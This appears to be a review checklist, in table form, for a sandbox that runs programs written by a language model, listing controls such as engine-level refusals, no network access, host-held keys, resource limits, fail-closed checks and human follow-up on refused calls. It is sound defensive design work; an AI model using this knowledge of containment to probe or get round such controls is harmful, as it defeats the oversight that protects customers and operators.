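| Check | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|
| The limits hold without the prompt or text filter | Refusal tests that run against the engine alone |
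| One table supplies the model's descriptions and handles the calls | No second list anywhere in the code |
| Unknown syntax, names and modules fail | A test with an invented example of each |
| Somebody has reviewed everything a program can reach | The list and its changes since the last release |
| Host functions return plain data | No live objects, connections or error objects |
| The host determines the customer and the limits | Random sequences of calls that never exceed them |
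| Keys stay in the host | A worker with an empty environment and no key files |
| Confidential results can't reach an outsider | A list of functions that read secrets and functions that send data |
| A failed program leaves no half-finished work | A queue, or calls that are safe to repeat |
| Time, memory and host calls have limits | A program that exceeds each limit and stops |
| Broken checks refuse | Tests that crash each check and the worker |
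| The worker has no network, including `localhost` | A failed connection attempt from inside the container |
| No worker serves two customers | The setting, and a test that data doesn't carry over |
| Somebody installs the engine's security patches | A name and a deadline |
| Refused calls reach a person | A recent log entry and what somebody did about it |
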